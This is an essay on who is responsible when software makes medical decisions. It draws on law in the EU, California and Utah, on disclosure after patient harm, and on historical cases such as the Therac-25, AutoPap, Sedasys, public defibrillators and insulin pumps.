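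In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to one. He writes mainly about state decisions, such as bail and welfare. He considers four possible grounds for the right: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He finds that none supports a general right. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning roughly one from a system whose accuracy, privacy and fairness meet a proper standard.

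Much of this also applies to medicine. If software misses fewer melanomas than dermatologists do, a rule that gave every patient a dermatologist instead would lead to more deaths.

But a good record with other patients does not answer the objection of the woman on dialysis. A right to have a person consider her objection is narrower than the right Huq rejects, since the software could still decide every case first and a person would review only the decisions that patients dispute. Similarly, Brown and Yamoah propose asking, before a health service buys any system, whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it.

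In Utah, patients can already ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and the Utah Office of AI Policy says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases. But the human review may not be quick. In Legion's psychiatric pilot, urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days before the case reaches the queue, plus any wait for the provider to open it.

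The human also has to examine the patient's case properly. Utah's draft law defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Under the draft, it would not be enough to review a sample, check afterwards, confirm that a form is complete, or let the output go ahead unless someone objects. A review also would not count if the reviewer had too many cases or too little time or information. If Utah applied this definition to patients' requests for a human, a doctor could not satisfy a request by clicking "approve" without evaluating the output for that patient.

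### What the law guarantees

#### Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

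A solely automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. A clinic in Spain therefore could not rely on its contract with a patient alone to let software clear her X-ray. This assumes that an all-clear affects her significantly enough for the rule to apply, which it probably does if it ends the search for a disease. The regulation also requires consent to be freely given, so patients' consent at the hospital that lengthened its own queue might be invalid in law as well as in ethics.

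Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both about credit checks, have strengthened these rights. In December 2023, the court held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital might not escape Article 22 by having a doctor sign whatever the software recommends.

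In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract of about €10 a month. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. That would work well for a ventilator score, since a hospital could tell the woman on dialysis that she would have got the ventilator without the points for her kidneys. It works less well for a photograph, because the explanation may be only that slightly different pixels would have produced a different score. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

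Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include software used to triage emergency patients, software public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and software insurers use to assess risk and set prices for health cover. Most diagnostic software, such as ChestLink, is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification, so Article 86 does not cover it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so patients will probably get little use from it before then.

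#### California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

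Because of that exemption, a patient who receives a notice in California can tell that no clinician has checked the message, which a patient can't tell from Doctronic's notice in Utah. But a provider can remove the notice after only a quick read of the message, and reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes. The law also covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to an eye-screening program that sorts photographs and prints a fixed result, even if no doctor ever saw the photographs.

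### Telling patients after harm

Injured patients often want to know what happened at least as much as they want money. In the early 1990s, Charles Vincent and colleagues surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were suing doctors in England. The respondents were satisfied with fewer than 15% of the explanations they had received.

Some American hospitals have since tried telling patients about errors promptly, apologising, and offering compensation where the care was at fault. After the University of Michigan's hospitals did this, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and the typical claim took about five months less to resolve. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement. At Massachusetts hospitals with a similar programme, only 5% of the harmful events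 it handled led to a claim or lawsuit. Telling patients about errors at least did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that many hospitals had feared.

An apology alone may do much less. Most American states encourage doctors to apologise by keeping their apologies out of court by law. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws did not reduce lawsuits, and that doctors who do not perform surgery became more likely to be sued. A patient who hears "I'm sorry" without an explanation may learn only that there is something to sue about.

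Patients' accounts of the programmes are less favourable than the claims data. Jennifer Moore and colleagues interviewed 30 patients and relatives who had been through one, and reported in 2017 that 18 described the experience as positive overall. The interviewees badly wanted to know what the hospital had done to stop the same thing happening again, but 24 had heard nothing about it.

#### Who can apologise for software?

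A program can write a moving apology in a second, but it cannot accept responsibility or decide to do better. A patient who receives such an apology before anyone has investigated may feel insulted when she realises this.

The apology should come from someone who could have acted differently and can change what happens next. The supervising physician could explain the medicine and arrange treatment, but if she never saw the case, an apology from her alone would again make her take the blame for a decision she did not control. If a faulty update caused the harm, the executive who released it should probably apologize. If the software missed a melanoma within its accepted error rate, the apology should come from whoever accepted that rate. That person may have no wrongdoing to admit, but can defend the choice and tell the woman whether the clinic has reconsidered it because of her case.

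When a safety incident causes a patient serious enough harm, English law already requires the hospital or clinic to have a representative tell her in person, give a true account of what it knows, and apologise. So if DERM wrongly clears a melanoma, an NHS hospital cannot rely on an app to tell the patient.

Somebody first has to notice the mistake. A doctor may realise that evening that she misread a scan, but software does not recheck a result unless someone runs it again. If the clinic has kept the photographs, though, it can run a corrected version of the software on all of them and call back every patient whose result changes. The software could recheck 20,000 old cases in an afternoon, far more than a doctor could.

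### Complaints, logs and the 24-hour rule

Utah's reporting rules differ between pilots. When a pilot lets software start new treatment, as Nolla's does, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Once the company reports one of these, the software immediately stops making decisions on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The company also files monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports that cover complaints, escalations and hard stops.

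The automatic pause is the strongest part of these rules because the software stops deciding alone without anyone having to prove that it caused the harm. But the pause also gives the company a reason to classify an event as less than severe. Cybernews describes the 24-hour duty as covering adverse events in general, which would make it harder to dispute whether the duty applies.

Doctronic's agreement is looser. The company must report complaints, and any bad outcome from a renewal that it learns of, but the clause sets no deadline. Legion must include complaints and adverse outcomes in its monthly reports, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, but a month is a long time to wait for a report about a drug that treats depression.

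A company can report only the harm it hears about, and people may not connect a stroke with an app the patient used two years earlier. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But physicians were still authorising every request at that point.

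Patients can complain directly to the state, which matters because a company may be slow to recognise its own mistakes. The office has forwarded non-safety customer-support questions to Doctronic. The Utah Legislature's *Health Care Patient Reporting to the Division of Professional Licensing* (2026) also requires health-care providers who hear of possible misconduct to explain how to report it to the licensing division. In the pilots, however, the division has agreed not to enforce some of its conduct rules, so a patient could report misconduct as instructed and find that the division has agreed not to act on it.

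Good records would help whoever investigates. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. Utah's draft law would also require hospitals to record in writing which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on, when a clinician must step in, and whom to tell when it fails. The version matters because the software that harmed a patient may have been replaced by the time anyone investigates.

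The reporting clauses in Doctronic's agreement require the company to report any harm it knows about to the state, but not to the patient. If a physician checking last month's renewals finds that a man should not have received his drug, these clauses don't require the company to tell him. The state could add a sentence requiring the company to call him.

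## How did earlier medical technologies change responsibility and care?

Congress first required American hospitals to report injuries from medical devices in 1990, after accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine whose manufacturer had told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Software could harm patients long before chatbots existed, and the worry that machines will distance doctors from patients is even older. Some earlier machines left every decision to the doctor but gave her less reason to talk to the patient. Others made part of the decision, so someone had to determine who was responsible for their errors.

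### Machines that came between doctor and patient

Doctors once had little to go on except what patients told them. In *Technological Medicine* (2009), Reiser retells the ancient Greek case of Silenus, who developed a fever after over-exertion and drinking. He had pains in his loins, a heavy head, a great thirst and no sleep. Silenus had felt or seen most of his symptoms himself, and his doctor learned of them from his description.

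In 1816 the French doctor René Laennec wanted to listen to the heart of a young woman in a Paris hospital. He thought it improper to put his ear to her chest, so he rolled up some paper and listened through the tube. Over the next three years he matched the chest sounds of living patients with the damage he found at autopsy. Doctors could now learn what was wrong inside a chest without depending on the patient's memory or honesty. Reiser sees a drawback in this, because a doctor who gets better evidence from an instrument has less reason to ask about the patient's life.

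Some doctors disliked the distance the stethoscope put between them and their patients. Fifty years later, according to the medical news site MDedge, a professor was still saying that anyone with ears should "use his ears and not a stethoscope". Listening through the instrument could also lead doctors to silence patients. Reiser's publisher, Cambridge University Press, repeats a story about Richard Baron, a Philadelphia doctor who told a patient, "Shhhh. I can't hear you while I'm listening."

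But the closeness whose loss critics regretted had mostly come from conversation. Kirkus Reviews, summarising an earlier history by Reiser in 1978, notes that physicians had once thought it ungentlemanly to handle a patient's body. The stethoscope put a tube between doctor and patient, but it also made examining the chest a normal part of a doctor's work. Lienhard, who broadcasts on the history of invention, finds the same contradiction in modern scans, which let a doctor study a patient's organs closely without being in the room or knowing the patient's name.

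X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895, and laboratory tests let radiologists and pathologists make part of a diagnosis without meeting the patient. The radiologist or pathologist was responsible for interpreting the film or sample correctly, and the doctor who had ordered the test was responsible for acting on the result.

Talking to the patient was still the most useful part of diagnosis after 80 years of X-rays, despite the fear that doctors would no longer need the patient's story. In 1975 John Hampton and colleagues followed 80 new patients at a British outpatient clinic. The referral letter and the patient's own account had already pointed to the final diagnosis in 66 of them, while examination or tests made the difference in only 14. But doctors did not always listen well. In a 1984 American study, Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel found that doctors who interrupted a patient's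 opening description did so after about 18 seconds on average. Nobody had timed doctors before the stethoscope, so it is hard to tell whether instruments made them listen less.

Dividing the responsibility meant that a test could work without anyone telling the patient the result, a problem that is easier to measure. Lawrence Casalino and colleagues reported in 2009 that, for about one in every 14 significant abnormal test results, American primary-care practices had failed to tell the patient or to record that they had done so.

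Computers often left doctors with less time for patients, although they were supposed to bring the two closer. Cambridge University Press (2009), introducing an interview with Reiser, described doctors who had spent thousands of dollars on online booking, virtual meetings and digital records so that they could spend more time with patients. But Christine Sinsky and colleagues, who watched 57 American doctors at work, reported in 2016 that they spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Even in the examination room, these tasks took up 37% of their time. American billing rules probably explain some of this, since they require so much documentation.

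Telemedicine also let clinicians treat patients without being in the same room. In 2015, Gerd Flodgren and colleagues reviewed 93 trials and found that patients with heart failure died at about the same rate whether or not their care included telemedicine. Distance need not make treatment less effective, but death rates do not show whether patients felt listened to.

Critics were therefore partly right about attention. But doctors still made the decisions when they used these technologies, so a patient who wanted an explanation could ask the doctor.

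### The Therac-25 and its missing safety locks

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, and a metal filter that absorbed much of the radiation before it reached the patient. The equipment for each kind of treatment sat on a turntable. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the radiation could kill the patient.

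An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent unsafe operation. Leveson and Turner explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years. Doctors still prescribed the dose and an operator still typed it in, but AECL had delegated to the software the less visible task of checking that the machine was safe to switch on.

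In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the mistake. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed a key to continue.

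The first dose felt to the patient like hot coffee poured on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. The same fault fatally injured another patient at the clinic three weeks after his accident.

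The last known accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. The program added one to this variable on every pass, but the variable could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed a button at exactly that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place.

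AECL was slow to accept that its machine was at fault. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, it suspected a faulty switch, although it had never reproduced the failure. It replaced the switch with a design it called safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". A year before the second accident at the Yakima hospital, the hospital reported a patient's strange burns, and the company replied that no malfunction could have caused them. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The bug was found because Fritz Hager, the physicist in Tyler, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

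The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective, and in February 1987 it told AECL to advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The repairs included hardware that could shut off the beam whatever the software did. The lawsuits whose outcomes Leveson and Turner report were settled, one before lawyers could question the programmer, so some families presumably received money. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official accident investigation. The public never received an authoritative account of who should have done what.

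Leveson and Turner think it is nearly useless to say that a software error caused the Therac-25 accidents. They also point to managers who did not follow up reports and to a safety analysis that left out the software. The Therac-20 supports their view. It had the same bug as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but when students at the University of Chicago repeatedly triggered the bug with their erratic typing, the machine only blew fuses.

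Hospitals also learned about each other's accidents mostly through informal contacts. A government study at the time found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The 1990 reporting law was a response to such gaps in information.

### Defibrillators that anyone may use

An automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall of a gym or airport, reads a collapsed person's heart rhythm through sticky pads and allows a shock only if the rhythm requires one. The machine makes the diagnosis, and a bystander who may have no training attaches the pads and presses the button. No clinician reviews the case before the shock, so the system is fully autonomous, and hardly anyone objects to it.

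In the United States, a federal statute of 2000, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, settled in advance most of the question of who is to blame when using a defibrillator causes harm. Anyone who uses one in an apparent emergency is immune from civil liability for the resulting harm, unless they were grossly negligent, reckless or worse. Whoever acquired the device is also immune, unless the harm came from their failure to tell the emergency services where it was, maintain it or train the staff likely to use it. Health professionals who use one as part of their job do not get this immunity, and the statute does not mention manufacturers. The rule shifts responsibility from the person at the scene to those who had time to prepare the device beforehand.

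U.S. states have their own laws protecting people who use public defibrillators from liability. *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* (Gilchrist, Schieb and colleagues, 2012) found that 41 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.) protected untrained rescuers, and another seven did so on conditions such as calling an ambulance. The other three protected only trained rescuers. Lawsuits were mainly about buildings that had no defibrillator or nobody trained to use one.

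Letting anyone use a defibrillator may increase how often they are used. *The Automated External Defibrillator*, a study of European laws, cites rates of 2.4% to 5% for use before the ambulance arrives where lay people need a certificate, and about 15% to 20% where anyone may use one. These places also differ in other ways, such as how many defibrillators they have.

Upkeep has been the weak point of defibrillators. Gilchrist and colleagues cite 370 deaths associated with malfunctioning devices between 1996 and 2005, and more than 50,000 devices affected by FDA advisories in 2005. Over 40% of jurisdictions did not require owners to register a defibrillator, so a manufacturer that discovered a fault might have no way of finding the affected devices. In one Iowa county, no site met all the recommended standards after two years, and owners had let batteries run down and pads expire.

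Copying this immunity for software that prescribes drugs would be a mistake. Fewer than 8% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital survive, so a bystander can hardly make things worse, and every minute spent looking for a doctor reduces the chance of success. Someone renewing a blood-pressure drug has far more to lose from an error and usually has time to ask a doctor. The law also protects volunteers, whereas a company that sells prescriptions is paid for the risk it takes.

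### Pap smears that nobody looked at

A Pap smear slide holds tens of thousands of cells from the cervix, and only a few may be abnormal. In the 1980s, American newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers. Congress tightened the rules in 1988, and regulations now limit a screener to 100 slides a day. Because machines do not get tired, automated screening was an obvious next step.

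On 5 May 1998 the FDA approved the AutoPap machine for the first reading of cervical cytology slides. According to a copy of the FDA's record in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the machine could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. It also had to select at least 15% for a second human check, and laboratories could not use it on slides they considered high-risk. Of 1,000 eligible women, as many as 250 could therefore receive an all-clear based on a slide that no person had examined. AutoPap's approval came 20 years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR for eye screening.

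According to Citeline's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel rejected this use in September 1996, and the company came back with results from about 31,500 slides. In the study described in Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, AutoPap missed fewer abnormal slides than the practice at the time and also raised fewer false alarms. That practice was not a very high standard. Federal guidelines required laboratories to recheck only 10% of slides, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*.

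Laboratories that used AutoPap to screen cervical smears remained responsible for the results. Their trained staff ran the machine under a qualified supervisor or director, and the laboratory issued the result as its own. A woman could complain to the laboratory whether AutoPap or a technician had missed her cancer. She might have wanted to know which had read her slide, but she did not need to know in order to complain.

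Laboratories used this permission. CAP Today's *How Pap test automation is playing out* reports that a laboratory at Kaiser, a large American health system, filed away about 20% of its cases without a technician looking at them. The laboratory was short of staff, and the doctor who described the arrangement called it "a godsend".

The best evidence on whether this was safe came later, from an English trial of more than 70,000 samples that Henry Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011. People who read slides with automated help found 8% fewer serious precancerous changes than people who read them without it. But the machine was very reliable when it cleared slides without human review. In routine screening, this step would have missed fewer than 1% of those changes.

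However, the field did not keep moving towards autonomy. A competing product from Cytyc used computer imaging to pick out parts of a slide for a person to examine. Hologic's Genius system reached the American market in 2024. It uses much newer AI, but the FDA describes it as a tool to assist in reviewing slides, so at least on paper it does less on its own than the 1998 machine.

### A sedation machine that failed

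Propofol is a sedative that works and wears off quickly, but a slight overdose can stop a patient's breathing. Under its American label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give it. Sedasys, a system from a Johnson & Johnson company, would have let the team performing a colonoscopy give propofol without an anaesthetist.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the clinician and the machine divided the work. The clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen, pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and checked that the patient was responsive by regularly prompting her to squeeze a handset. If her oxygen began to fall, the machine paused the drug and restarted it at a lower rate. If she stopped breathing, it stopped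 the drug, and only a clinician could restart it.

Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, note that the machine could reduce sedation but could not deepen it. This was a sensible way to share the decision, because the software could act alone only on the side of caution. They also list this limit among the reasons the machine failed, along with dosing that was too slow for short procedures and sedation too light to satisfy patients and doctors.

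AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA initially rejected Sedasys, although its advisory panel had supported approval. American anaesthesiologists welcomed the decision. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that their society had complained about a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness. Anaesthesiologists stood to lose work to the machine, but their concerns had merit. In a randomised trial, Sedasys patients had fewer adverse events than patients on the usual drugs, 5.8% against 8.7%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*. However, the FDA found that Sedasys more often sedated people more deeply than intended.

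The agency approved it on 3 May 2013 for adults in reasonably good health, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was on site for emergencies. To have that condition lifted, the company had to study 7,430 patients and show with 99% confidence that the professional would need to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000, a test it would fail if two patients needed rescue. Utah's prescribing pilots, by comparison, can relax their supervision after a few hundred cases, though renewing a prescription is much safer than sedating someone.

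A second study would have tested whether the staff supervising the machine responded to its alarms. If they failed to respond to even one while treating 866 patients, the condition might have had to stay. Regulators of prescribing software could use a similar test, since Utah does not appear to check whether its reviewing physicians notice mistakes.

Gapinski (2016) reports that the company stopped selling Sedasys in March 2016 with little explanation. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions slow sales, opposition from anaesthesiologists and a wider restructuring. The FDA's condition probably hurt sales too, because a hospital had less reason to buy a machine that replaced an anaesthetist if it had to keep one nearby. Responsibility never really shifted from clinicians, because a physician-led team was with the patient throughout.

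### Insulin pumps that patients supervise

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can let acids build up to dangerous levels in their blood. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. It was called a "hybrid" because users still had to enter their meals.

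In a six-month trial of 168 people, published in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues found that the closed-loop group increased the time their glucose was in the target range from 61% to 71% of the day, a gain of nearly two and a half hours. The comparison group, who used a sensor and pump without automatic control, stayed at 59%.

The patient supervises a closed-loop insulin system herself, because it may change the dose hundreds of times a day, too often for a clinician to approve each change. She can see her glucose level, notice that she feels shaky, and take back control. Her doctor is responsible for recommending the system and helping to set it up, and the manufacturer is responsible for the software. The patient's own responsibility is not really new, since she used to calculate every dose herself. Some patients were so keen to hand over this work that they built their own closed-loop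 systems before any company sold one, and published the code for others to use at their own risk.

Relying on patients to supervise the software has risks. A patient who forgets to enter a meal can easily get the blame for a bad night, even if the software should have handled the omission. Patients also cannot catch faults that are hidden from them. In 2024 the maker of one widely used pump recalled a version of its phone app that could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths.

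### How today's systems compare

The older machines that acted or made decisions differ from one another as much as they differ from AI. The table compares them with Doctronic's renewal software on four points.

| Machine | What it decides | Can outsiders inspect the rule? | Who chose it for this patient? | How far can one fault spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Whether the beam is safe to switch on | No, AECL refused to release its code | A clinician | All 11 machines |
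| Public defibrillator | Shock or no shock | Partly | Nobody, it was the nearest one | Every device of that model |
| AutoPap | Whether a slide is clear | Partly, mostly by testing | The laboratory | Every laboratory using it |
| Sedasys | When to reduce or stop one drug | Yes, the FDA published the main limits | A clinician | Every machine, but with staff present |
| Closed-loop insulin | The dose of one hormone | Partly, or fully if patients share the code | Doctor and patient | Every pump with that software |
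| Doctronic | Whether to renew about 190 drugs | Mostly no | The patient | Every user at once |

The range of the task probably matters most. A defibrillator makes one decision from one signal, so engineers can test it on thousands of recorded heartbeats and know fairly well what it will do. Renewal software has to detect many reasons a drug might no longer be right. By this measure, Nolla's acne app, with its eight creams, is closer to AutoPap than to Doctronic, and a general chatbot is further from AutoPap than both.

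AECL needed more than two years after the accidents in Tyler to finish correcting its machines. A company that runs its software centrally could correct a similar bug for everyone in an afternoon, but it could also introduce one just as fast. The older machines stayed the same long enough for users to learn their quirks, although the operator in Tyler had learned to ignore the warnings.

Conversation is the most unusual feature of automated clinical systems. A defibrillator speaks, but only to give fixed instructions such as "stand clear." Software that can hold a conversation reverses the change that worried Reiser. Laennec's stethoscope gave doctors evidence that did not depend on the patient's story, whereas a chatbot that renews prescriptions often has little more than that story and a medication record. The chatbot may ask more questions than a busy doctor would, but it also brings back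 a weakness of medicine before the stethoscope. If a patient forgets a symptom or is ashamed to mention it, no doctor is listening to her chest for signs of the problem.

### Was every new technology feared and then accepted?

The stethoscope was feared at first and then accepted, as defenders of medical AI often say every new technology was. X-rays almost reversed this pattern. Doctors and the public took them up eagerly within months, and the burns and cancers became clear later. Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally died in 1904 after years of working with X-rays, yet shoe shops were still X-raying customers' feet in the 1950s. People were also too trusting of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. A medical physicist quoted by Leveson and Turner wrote that "we have been spoiled by this success", referring to the good safety record of earlier machines.

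Other technologies were never widely accepted. Sedasys lasted less than three years after approval. The FDA approved PAPNET, another automated reader of Pap smears, in 1995, and the approval ended in 2009. Few people outside the field remember either of them, so lists of inventions that doctors wrongly resisted rarely include them, and leaving them out makes acceptance look inevitable.

People also tend to remember disasters. Engineers still study the Therac-25, while AutoPap cleared slides for years without becoming famous as a success or a scandal. People who use famous examples to argue about AI are therefore likely to be comparing the best outcome with the worst.

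People often accepted a technology only after they had changed the machine or the rules around it, so acceptance also doesn't prove that the critics were wrong. Engineers added hardware locks to the Therac-25, and lawmakers passed immunity laws for defibrillator use. Artificial respirators, the subject of Reiser's chapter "Promising rescue, preventing release", saved many lives but also kept some patients alive with no prospect of recovery. Families and doctors had no settled way to decide when to stop, and in 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court had to rule on whether Karen Ann Quinlan's father could ask for her respirator to be switched off. Doctors and patients accepted electronic records despite a real loss of attention because they had little choice.

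### Is this time different?

Medical AI has precedents, so the claim that it is unlike anything before it is too broad. The United States has allowed machines to issue medical findings without human review since at least 1998, and untrained people have used machines that diagnose heart rhythms for about as long. Those examples offer many lessons for the use of software that does one narrow task in a clinic, such as reading a retinal photograph.

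The claim is much stronger for software that talks to patients at home about many conditions. Each older arrangement for responsibility depended on something that such software may lack. People accepted the defibrillator because the alternative was almost certain death. AutoPap left the high-risk slides to people, and Sedasys had a clinical team in the room. An insulin pump user has managed her own disease for years and can see the blood glucose level that the software is meant to control. A patient whose chatbot renews the wrong drug may have no warning symptoms for months.

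The Therac-20 suggests one protection that works even if nobody notices the error. Its fuses stopped the beam without any information from the faulty program. A pharmacy's computer could similarly block dangerous doses and combinations even if the chatbot had approved them, provided that it used separate software and checked the patient's full list of medicines.
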